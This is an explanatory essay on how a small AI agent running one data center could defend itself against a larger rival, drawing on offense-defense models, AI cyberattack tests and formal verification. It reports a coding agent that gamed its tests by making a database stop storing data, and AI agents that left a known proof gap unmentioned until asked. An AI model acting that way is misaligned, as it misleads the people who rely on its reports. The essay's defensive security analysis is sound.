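As both sides add troops, the attacker at first benefits by exploiting gaps in the defense, but eventually the defender has enough troops to fill them. With five units, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the one unit of attackers that can fit there.

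A party that keeps its spending fixed doesn't benefit from this later stage, because the pattern assumes that both sides' investments rise together. If the defender stays at one unit while the attacker grows from one to ten, the attacking force that breaks through rises from 0.8 to 8. But a defender that starts with five units can stop an attacker with 5,000, at least in this model, because there is only room for ten to attack at once. Beyond that limit, the rival's size again makes no difference, this time because of crowding and regardless of its motive. A small site also has fewer approaches to guard. With two instead of ten, the agent needs one unit of defenders instead of five.

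The model's weak point is that it has only one round of fighting. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that extra rounds would not typically change the pattern, which is plausible when both sides are growing but much less so when they are unequal. Under the model's rule for losses, a wave of one attacking unit destroys half a unit of defenders. The attacker with 5,000 units could therefore lose its first wave and send a second through the resulting gap. To stop it, the agent would need reserves that grow with the attacker's.

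Their model of cyberattacks is about zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that developers and users don't yet know about. Suppose a program has ten such flaws and defenders find and fix five at random. An attacker that finds all ten can use only the remaining five, even if it becomes a thousand times larger. But one flaw may be enough for an attack, and to get rid of them all, defenders have to find them faster than new ones appear. The defender in this model is everyone who wants the program fixed, so a small agent could benefit from the work of much larger ones. If it writes its own software, it has to do all the searching itself.

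Missile defense is the worst of their examples for an agent that wants to stay small. Suppose each interceptor has an even chance of destroying the missile it targets, and every missile that gets past the interceptors hits. Against ten missiles, the defender needs four interceptors per missile to bring the expected number of hits below one. Against 1,000 missiles, four per missile would let about 62 through, so the defender needs ten.

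| Missiles fired | Interceptors needed for less than one expected hit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40 |
| 100 | 700 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 |

The attack has grown a hundredfold, and the defense has to grow 250-fold. This is worse for the defender than the earlier case of a rival that attacks regardless of its losses, where the defense has to grow only in proportion to the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could solve the problem by filling the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

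### Why a middling balance can be the worst

A shift toward defense may not always help a satiable agent. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that it doesn't always help states. In their model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because a little spending is enough to deter attack. They do worst when offense has an intermediate advantage, because peace requires heavy spending and the wars that do happen are long and destructive. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be short, and the winner never has to arm again.

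Heavy arms spending makes war more attractive because it lowers the value of peace. Suppose two states each earn one unit a year, and the winner of a war would collect both incomes forever without needing an army. Leaving aside delay and the cost of the war itself, a state that spends a tenth of its income on arms would attack only if its chance of winning were above 45 percent. If it spends half, a chance above 25 percent is enough. Even if that state had no interest in its neighbor's income, it would attack if its chance of winning were above 50 percent, because victory would free the half of its income that it spends on arms. A satiable agent that devotes much of its resources to defense could likewise become an aggressor just to free those resources.

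Bressler and colleagues also find that extra arms matter most when neither side has an advantage. In the simple contest formula, if an attacker and defender start out equally armed and the attacker doubles its spending, its chance of success rises from 50 to 67 percent at λ = 1, but only from 1 to 2 percent at λ = 99. Refusing to match a rival's growth therefore adds the most risk when the balance is close to even.

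Their most surprising claim, that a very large offensive advantage can be better than a moderate one, is of little help to a small agent. Their basic model gives the two states identical resources and arms, so each has a similar chance of winning and enjoying the peace afterward. An agent with one data center would almost always lose, and the loser's payoff in the model is zero.

Two of their historical examples show the difference. For more than a century before 1600, Japan consisted of hundreds of independent states, partly because warlords found it hard to conquer and hold large areas. New technology and military organization then allowed three successive leaders to unite the country, and a long period of peace and prosperity followed. In China, better siege technology helped the state of Qin conquer its rivals within nine years, ending a period of war that had lasted since 475 BC. In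 both cases, the small states lasted only as long as conquest was difficult. Bressler and colleagues count such unifications as possible gains in welfare, because the survivors no longer had to pay for arms or fight one another.

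## Cyberattack and cyberdefense with AI

A neighbor that can break into the data-center agent's computers may not need to capture its building. An intruder could shut the machines down, steal their output or secretly put them to work for someone else. The agent is also software running on those machines, so an intruder could copy it, delete it or change its goals. An agent that loses control of its computers may have no way to resist, unlike a defeated country, whose people may still resist the conqueror.

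A satiable agent therefore needs to know whether AI makes a small party's systems easier to break into or easier to protect. People already use AI to attack and defend computer networks, so the evidence is more direct than evidence from the history of wars between states. But nearly all of it comes from companies and test networks, and some goes out of date within months.

### How size affects attack and defense

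Researchers have argued for decades over whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects nine arguments for each side and considers how AI might change them. He finds the subject too complex for a single answer about which side AI will help. Cost figures don't settle the question either, since an earlier report that Lohn coauthored found that estimates for an offensive operation varied by a factor of a million. Some of that range presumably comes from comparing very different operations. If it were all uncertainty about one attack, λ could be anywhere from 0.01 to 10,000.

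Several of the arguments are relevant to an agent's size. Attackers need only one success, and they choose whom to strike and when, but defenders decide which machines and programs an intruder has to get through. The data-center agent's computers have one job, so the agent could remove every program the job doesn't require and cut most connections to the outside. A neighbor that runs a continent can't simplify its systems nearly as much, and each extra machine is another possible way in.

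Lohn writes that small organizations can't afford large security teams or the most talented people. They can still buy antivirus software from one company and protection against floods of traffic from another. Some large firms also monitor their clients' systems, repair flaws and share information about attacks. An AI agent might make up for a lack of talent more easily than a small company can, because running a skilled AI defender could cost much less than a skilled person's salary.

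Relying on software that everybody shares is risky because it is an obvious source of systemic vulnerabilities, which Lohn lists among the attackers' advantages. If the agent writes its own programs instead, a neighbor can't attack it with a flaw discovered elsewhere, but nobody else will help the agent find its mistakes.

Cyberattacks might also let weaker actors retaliate. Lohn notes that the low cost of entry may let a smaller, less advanced country threaten the many digital targets of a more advanced one. Even an agent with a single data center might damage some of a much larger neighbor's computers. The threat works only if the agent still controls its own machines after the first attack and the neighbor has left important systems exposed.

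Deterrence has other problems in this setting. Lohn also examines 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jervis collected with Jason Healey and Divyam Nandrajog. According to two of them, attackers are hard to identify quickly or exactly, and a successful defense does not discourage further attempts.

### Too small to be worth attacking

Many small organizations have relied on being unattractive targets. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call companies that lag behind in security "trailing-edge organizations". These companies depend on old software, employ too few security staff and are slow to install fixes. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, and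 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

Murphy and Stone think this neglect may have been a reasonable gamble. Before AI, people had to carry out many of the steps in an attack, from choosing a target to moving through its network. There were far fewer trained attackers than vulnerable companies, partly because people with those skills could earn a good living legally and partly because attackers sometimes went to prison. A small company often wasn't worth a skilled attacker's time. Attackers made the same calculation as the profit-seeking rival in the budget formulas, except that their main cost was their own labor rather than the victim's defenses. AI reduces that labor cost even if the victim has changed nothing.

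A recent test gives some idea of how far the cost of a cyberattack has fallen. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks for AI models to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest network, which has stronger security than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke through it without human help. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven that finished, at a median of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

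The test left out much of what protects a real network, and nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' use for hacking. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any well-protected organization. But it thought the latest models could possibly, or even probably, break into some British company networks, especially those without basic protections.

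When each attempt costs $168, it is very hard to protect a valuable site by making attacks unprofitable. If a break-in is worth $10 million to the attacker, attacks are profitable on average even when only one in 50,000 succeeds. The agent could make a break-in worth less by keeping valuable data elsewhere or making stolen copies useless, but otherwise its defenses have to be close to perfect.

If a network has no flaw that a particular model can find, the model's thousandth attempt will probably fail for the same reason as its first, so an attacker gains less from repeated attempts than it would if each were an independent chance. GPT-5.6 Sol kept failing on a network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into every time, so the attacker's skill seems to have mattered much more than its luck. In terms of contest success functions, decisiveness was very high. OpenAI released all three models between July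 and November 2026, and the success rate went from zero to 100 percent in that time. A slight difference in skill between a small agent's defenses and its attackers may therefore determine whether the agent is quite safe or loses everything.

### A contest between AI agents

One experiment had AI agents attack and defend at the same time. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform where people practice hacking. In each match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had one agent to protect its own machine and another to attack its opponent's, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent started with full control of its machine, while the attacking agent started with only its target's address. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and together the matches produced 46 attempts to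 attack and 46 to defend.

| What counted as success | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker got into the machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| The defender also kept the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| The defender did both, and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders succeeded about twice as often as attackers by the loosest standard, and the difference was statistically significant. It was not significant under either of the stricter standards, but there were so few matches that either side could still have a real advantage. Fixing one flaw and breaking into a machine also aren't equally difficult, so comparing their success rates doesn't yield anything like a λ.

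The data-center agent mainly needs to keep intruders out while keeping its machines running. Only seven defenders did both and also fixed a flaw. Attackers broke into only 13 of the 46 machines, but 21 defenders fixed nothing. At least eight machines therefore survived with all their flaws in place, because the attackers weren't good enough to find or use them. Those eight would have been at serious risk against a better attacker.

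Claude Sonnet 4 was released in May 2025, and both attack and defense have improved greatly since. Balassone and colleagues did not control how difficult the machines were, and the lead firm in the study, Alias Robotics, makes the software that ran the agents. The short matches probably also favored whichever task takes less time to start. In the real world, a defender may have months to prepare and an attacker may have months to look for a way in.

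### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it, but a defender can often fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. An AI that improved only at exploiting flaws would therefore help attackers more than defenders, while one that improved at finding them could help both.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organizations in April 2026, is a useful test of this distinction. Anthropic thought the model so dangerous that it started Project Glasswing, which gives companies that maintain important software access to it and up to $100 million in usage credits. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the AI research group Epoch AI, collected the public evidence in June.

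Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploitation. It combined about 15 tests into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AISI, also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Only one of the tests in Epoch AI's index was explicitly about defense, so it can't be used to tell whether defenders gained as much.

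The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organizations that used Mythos Preview, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that the latest models, including Mythos Preview, did a year's worth of its usual testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

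These figures may partly reflect a sudden increase in the companies' spending on the search. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. The startup AISLE claims that even some small models with freely available weights can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms. It is good at building exploits, so it can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves people a lot of time.

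The results for curl, a widely used code library, are the most encouraging for a small agent. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model had found more advanced kinds of issues than earlier tools had. If careful auditing can leave so little for a much stronger attacker to find, an agent that runs a few well-audited programs may not need to strengthen its defenses as its neighbor grows. However, Mythos Preview may have missed serious flaws, and newer models are better attackers.

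### One patch for everyone

As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's vulnerability model, a small agent can benefit from checks like these while supplying only part of the resources they require. Suppose it takes 1,000 units of resources to find and fix a flaw in a program that 10,000 agents use. If the agents contribute equally, each supplies a tenth of a unit, but an agent with the only copy of a program has to supply all 1,000. A patch also protects all 10,000 users at once, whereas a missile interceptor can defend only one place at a time.

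The supply of patches has grown quickly. In early November 2026, the head of the NCSC said that the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs the AI model host Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't.

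Patches can help attackers too, since comparing the old code with the new may reveal the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, Epoch AI) describes a test with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The model used fixes for Firefox that the developers had published but not yet sent to users to create working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each cost about $1,000. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), more than 200 million people use Firefox, so one such attack could have reached many targets before any of them could install the fix.

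Patching quickly now matters more as a result. Murphy and Stone cite 2017 research in which attackers took about three weeks on average to turn a vulnerability into an exploit. A company that installed every update within two weeks would usually have been in time. An attacker that can build its exploit before the update ships has a two-week head start on the same company. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now advises organizations to patch internet-facing systems within hours.

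For the data-center agent, λ therefore changes over the life of each flaw. Before anyone knows about the flaw, an attacker has to put effort into finding it. Once a fix is public, attacking takes very little effort until the agent installs the update. After that, the neighbor can't use the flaw against the agent, no matter how many resources it has. The agent can shorten the dangerous period by installing updates at once, but it can't make them arrive sooner. Until they do, it can only disconnect or switch off the affected program.

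### The organizational brake

Many defenders can't act that fast even when they have the tools. *One does not simply defend agentically*, a September 2026 post by NCSC's Dave Chismon, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are all technical and defensive problems are all political. A defender has to persuade an organization to allow changes, while an attacker mostly has to make something work.

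*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chismon also thinks AI suits attack better than defense. An attacking AI gets a clear signal when an exploit succeeds, but a defending AI often can't tell whether its work made any difference. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas defenders work on the live systems they are trying to protect, and a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the same outage an attacker wanted. Chismon remarks that some board members would see little difference between the two outages, except that they can reprimand the defender. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

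An AI agent running its own systems would avoid some of this delay. It could decide on a patch within seconds because it has no board to convince and no staff with limited working hours. The other difficulties would remain, since they have little to do with organizations. In the experiment by Balassone and colleagues, the defending agents didn't need anyone's permission, yet 14 of the 25 that fixed a flaw failed to keep their service fully available. If a satiable agent wants only the output of its data center, every outage takes away some of what it is trying to protect.

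Testing each patch on spare machines would reduce this risk, and a large agent has an advantage in doing so. If it owns a thousand data centers, it can try the patch in one and lose at most a tenth of a percent of its output. An agent with a single data center has to reserve some of its machines for testing or risk all of them at once. But if 2 percent of its machines are enough for realistic tests today, they should still be enough after its neighbor has doubled in size.

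Defenders get no clear signal that their defenses have worked, and this is a worse problem for an AI agent than for a company. The absence of an alarm could mean that nobody has broken in, or that an intruder went undetected. An intruder who can alter the agent's software might also alter its judgment about whether anything is wrong. The agent could set up a separate monitor to watch it, but then it would have to protect the monitor and trust it not to develop aims of its own, as with the guard whose demands have no limit.

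Governments may provide some of this defense. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes an NCSC plan to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. If such a service covered small agents, they would benefit from the government's scale, as weak states benefited from a powerful patron, but they would have to give the government access to their computers.

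### Record patches, then more attacks

For most of 2026, defenders seemed to be doing better than Chismon's argument would suggest. In late September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This was still true in early November, when the NCSC warned that a rise was coming.

This might mean that AI was helping defenders more, but Sanabria (2026) offers another explanation in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*. He guesses that criminals were still doing well with flaws that were years old, and he thinks attackers only do the extra work of finding new ones when they have to. If he is right, AI could have made new attacks much easier without changing the number of attacks very much, at least for a while.

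The lull did not last. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October that some people named "Black October". Lambert expects the rapid rise in known vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off, but he also sees emergency responders' heavy workload as a sign that the system is working. On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open-weight models. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission.

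These attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks that good basic security can prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though later versions may be stealthier. So far, the rise has mostly hurt organizations that neglected basic security. An AI agent that never forgets to install an update or disable an old password should do much better.

But these attackers are a poor guide to the data-center agent's worst neighbor. A criminal who wants money can move on to an easier victim, while a neighbor that wants this particular data center, or wants to eliminate a possible rival, has a reason to keep searching after the easy vulnerabilities are fixed. It might also use a better model than any criminal has and find a flaw that nobody else knows about.

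### Staying small and staying current

Defenders can prepare for that neighbor by attacking their own systems first. The main argument for giving them offensive AI is that they can't fix flaws they haven't found, and a weaker tool will miss flaws that a stronger attacker can find. Project Glasswing therefore gives defenders a dangerous model before most attackers have one. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC also expect advanced AI to help defenders harden their systems and detect threats. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI.

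Offensive AI brings back the security dilemma. The programs used in the attacks that the NCSC reported in November were originally for red teaming, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weak points. Because the same program can serve either purpose, this is close to Jervis's case of offensive and defensive arms that look alike. If a satiable agent acquires a model that can break into the agent's own network, the model can probably break into its neighbors' networks too, and the neighbors can't easily tell which use the agent intends.

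How good the agent's model has to be depends on which models its attackers use. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private, so an agent they refuse to serve would have to rely on open-weight models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best of these, GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government center that evaluates AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

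A six-month lag can matter because AI capabilities can change sharply in that time. In the Zero Energy test, models released less than six months apart had success rates of zero and 100 percent. If a neighbor's new model can find a flaw in January and the agent has no model that can find it until July, the agent is exposed for those six months unless someone else finds and fixes it sooner. A shrinking lag helps an agent without access to the best models, but it also gives more attackers the same tools. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that defenders will have less time to prepare.

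A satiable agent can become more capable without owning more by replacing its old defenses with better ones. If attacking its own network cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median success in the Zero Energy test, a weekly test would cost less than $9,000 a year. An agent that owns a data center could easily pay that out of its output, provided that its goals leave it something to spare.

The neighbor can run many more searches, perhaps a million for each one the agent runs. This matters less if there are few flaws to find. Murphy and Stone note that a fixed system has a finite number of vulnerabilities, but real systems keep changing, and new features, new staff and even repairs can introduce new flaws. An expansionist agent can't avoid most of these changes, but a satiable one could run the same small set of programs for decades and change them only to fix mistakes. Machine-checked proofs might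 rule out some kinds of mistake, although they would not help if someone discovered a weakness in the underlying cryptography.

An agent can easily buy access to a model only while somebody is willing to sell it. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, and AISI got its results with safeguards switched off, an option ordinary customers don't have. A supplier might also raise its price, cut the agent off or sell it a model designed to miss certain flaws. Competition among several suppliers would limit these risks. If only the expansionist neighbor has the best model, the agent must either rely on defenses that are months out of date or let the neighbor it most needs to keep out check its security.

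## Formally verified software

An agent that tests its own software can fix every flaw it finds and still not know whether any remain. Suppose one flaw remains, and each unit of searching has a 1 percent chance of finding it. A neighbor that does 100 units of searching has a 63 percent chance of finding the flaw, and one that does 1,000 is almost certain to find it. If no flaw remains, the chance is zero however much the neighbor searches.

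Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking every step, that a program does what its written specification requires. Such a proof can rule out some kinds of flaw. Better testing raises λ, but a rich enough neighbor can still overcome it by spending more. If the agent proves that a program never writes outside its own area of memory, every attack that relies on such writes fails however much the attacker spends, so λ against those attacks is in effect infinite.

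CompCert, a verified compiler, shows this difference in practice. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. According to the seL4 project, which develops another verified program, researchers spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. They found no errors in its middle stage, though they had found some in that stage of every other compiler they tested. As of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which their tool had not found any errors that produced wrong code.

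### A proof about a bank account

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, give a small example of a specification. A bank's program has to create accounts in a ledger and look up their balances. One requirement, in plain English, is:

*For every account name and every ledger, if the ledger has no account with that name, then creating the account and looking up its balance gives 0.*

A simple program could meet this requirement by adding an entry with the new name and a balance of 0 to the front of the ledger. To look up a balance, it would read from the front until it reached the right name. The proof is short. Once the program has created the account, the first entry has the new name, so a lookup of that name stops there and returns 0. A proof checker such as Lean or Isabelle confirms that each step follows from the program's definition and the rules of logic, without having to try any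 particular ledger.

Suppose the programmer left room for only 1,000 accounts, and the program silently ignores a request for one more. A tester who tried a few dozen small ledgers would not notice the bug. But nobody could complete the proof, because it must also cover full ledgers, where the lookup finds nothing.

The checker would also accept a program that erases the whole ledger before adding the new account. The new account would still have a balance of 0, but all the other customers would have lost their money. To rule this out, somebody has to think to require that creating an account leaves every other balance unchanged.

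### A kernel and a helicopter

For a long time, proofs about useful programs took enormous effort. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls all access to the hardware. A flaw in the kernel can expose everything else on the machine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof that the kernel's C code, except its startup code, follows a precise specification. The proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. It is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, roughly nine times the effort of designing and writing the kernel. About 11 of those years went into work specific to seL4 and the rest into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

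According to Trustworthy Systems, testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Many were simple typos, but Klein and colleagues write that they were often enough to crash the kernel or create a security hole.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested such software against attackers in a program called HACMS. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) describes how researchers used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code on a small quadcopter. They also divided its main computer into partitions, so that an intruder in one could not reach the others. Professional testers then tried to break in and failed. The researchers then applied this approach to Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that the testers had earlier taken over completely. The testers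 had six weeks to break in again and could not. Cofer (2018), who worked on the program, writes that the testers had all the design documents, source code and compiled programs, so the defense did not depend on secrecy.

Six weeks of human effort is a weak test compared with what AI models can now attempt. A second experiment is more informative because it didn't depend on the testers' skill at getting in. DARPA gave the testers control of the partition that ran the helicopter's camera, and they still could not reach anything else, even when DARPA repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that hackers at the DEF CON convention could also do whatever they liked with the quadcopter's video camera but could not move on to command and control.

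Partitions like these would let the data-center agent verify much less software. It could prove its kernel and a few critical programs correct, then confine everything else to partitions where a break-in would do limited damage.

### What AI has done to the cost of proof

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., September 2025) tested whether AI models could write verified programs from 12,504 specifications. The models succeeded on 82 percent of those in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but on only 27 percent of those in Lean. On a related task in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

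Those tasks mostly concerned single functions. Ye and colleagues tested whole collections of code, in which a change to one file can invalidate proofs in another. The best model they tried, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, met 87 percent of the individual requirements but fully completed only 27 of 43 collections within 90 minutes each. Most of the requirements it missed concerned properties that hold across a whole program. The number of fully completed collections matters more for security, because any unproven requirement may leave a flaw undetected. OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

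*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about cost. The two MIT researchers verified xv6, a small operating system for teaching, by planning the proof and having AI coding agents write it.

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C (7,500 verified), 600 of assembly (unverified) | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
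| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Effort on the proof | About 20 person-years | Two researchers with AI agents, 102 days |
| Level of the proof | C code, on one processor core | Compiled program, on several cores |
| Shows that each request to the kernel finishes | Yes | No |

If a year of a researcher's time costs $200,000, seL4's proof cost about $530 per verified line of C. For their xv6 proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, or about 45 cents per line. Including both researchers' full-time work for 102 days raises this to about $17, not counting the cloud machines they rented. The comparison is rough because the two proofs establish different things, but that alone can't explain a fall of more than 90 percent. The xv6 proof is in some ways more demanding, since it covers the compiled program and so doesn't rely on the compiler being correct.

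Other projects suggest that xv6 is not a special case. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a specialist describes building a verified system, from an application down to a chip design, by directing AI agents on his own for five weeks of evenings and weekends. He doesn't claim that others could do the same. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, a much more widely used type of processor than the one xv6 runs on.

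The largest effort so far covers more software but proves less about it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in their compiled form, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A security property might be that a library never reads memory it shouldn't, which is a weaker guarantee than that it always gives the right answer. For an agent worried mainly about intruders, proving the weaker guarantee may be the better use of effort.

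The remaining work is deciding what to prove, and people still do much of it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts to their AI agents, which together were about three times as long as their paper.

### What a proof leaves open

A specification can be wrong. Klein and colleagues concede that, as a cynic might say, a verified program has exactly the same bugs as its specification, but they reply that seL4's specification is a third as long as its C code and easier to reason about. Such mistakes are still hard to see. Kaashoek and Zeldovich believed they had almost finished proving that xv6's files survive a power failure, but their theorem did not show this because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every reboot. The AI agents had recorded the problem in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full, and raised it only when asked whether the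 work was complete.

An AI trying to finish a task may also exploit a gap in the requirements. In *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by stopping it from storing data. The altered database passed every test, and it would have passed formal verification too if the requirements had omitted storage.

The proof checker could contain an error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean had a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a false proof, and recommends extra tests of AI-written Lean code before anyone relies on it. This risk is low for an ordinary program but higher for a small agent whose neighbor might write a proof specifically to exploit such a bug. Running the proof through two independent checkers would reduce the risk.

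Hardware is harder to check. Every proof about software assumes a model of the machine, and the machine may behave differently. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on real and simulated processors and found 35 differences from their model. Most were harmless, but in one serious case the model's disk carried out requests strictly in order and the simulated computer's disk did not. They corrected the model and redid the affected proofs. Such tests would not reliably find a back door hidden by a chip's manufacturer.

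Secrets can also leak through side channels, such as how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses. Many specifications don't cover these leaks because they describe only what a program outputs. The xv6 proof doesn't rule out one program learning another's data, even by simpler means than side channels.

A proof also doesn't help against an intruder with a stolen password, since the program is supposed to let in whoever has it. A neighbor could trick the data-center agent into granting access. The agent's judgment comes from a trained neural network, and nobody knows how to write a specification for not being fooled, let alone prove that a network meets it. The agent's best option may be to run the network inside a verified system that blocks certain actions, such as sending out a copy of the network's weights, whatever the network outputs.

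Most code has no proof, and the connections between verified parts can fail too. Anjana Rajan warns in her abstract for the 2026 seL4 summit that a system can remain unpredictable even if each component behaves exactly as proven.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Security software usually depends on cryptography as well as on correct code. Suppose the data-center agent accepts new instructions only with a valid digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. The agent can prove that its checking program follows the signature scheme exactly. But its belief that nobody can forge a signature depends on some mathematical problem being too hard to solve in practice, and nobody has proved this for the schemes in common use. If the neighbor finds a way to solve the problem, the program will accept its forgeries, even though the proof about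 the program is still correct.

An assumption of this sort recently proved weaker than people thought. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that keeps the internet secure. The flaws are in the mathematics itself. The companies said that the flaws do not immediately threaten the public or affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards, meant to withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

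The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are keeping their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries private. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much easier an attack has become, or whether any verified program depends on the affected schemes.

Newer mathematics is not automatically safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes a separate attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can confirm it works by running the code.

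A neighbor's wealth therefore still matters in cryptography. The December findings came from companies with some of the strongest models in the world, and those companies reported them. An expansionist neighbor with a similar lead would have good reason to keep a weakness secret and use it. The agent could require two signatures based on different mathematics, so the neighbor would have to break both schemes. It could also accept fewer instructions from outside.

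### The size of the system and the size of the rival

How much work a proof takes depends on the program. Verifying xv6 would have taken Kaashoek and Zeldovich just as long if its future attackers had a million computers instead of one. Likewise, the data-center agent doesn't have to redo its proofs if its neighbor grows a thousandfold. By contrast, an agent defending itself by force against a rival that ignores its own losses has to double its budget whenever the rival doubles its attack.

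A satiable agent has to redo proofs when its own software changes. One change to seL4 altered less than 5 percent of the code but undermined assumptions throughout the kernel. Verifying it took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original proof effort. AI has made such updates much easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved their proof 26 times to a new version of xv6. The typical update took 35 minutes of AI work, though the slowest took 12 hours. An agent that rarely changes its programs would seldom have to redo its proofs.

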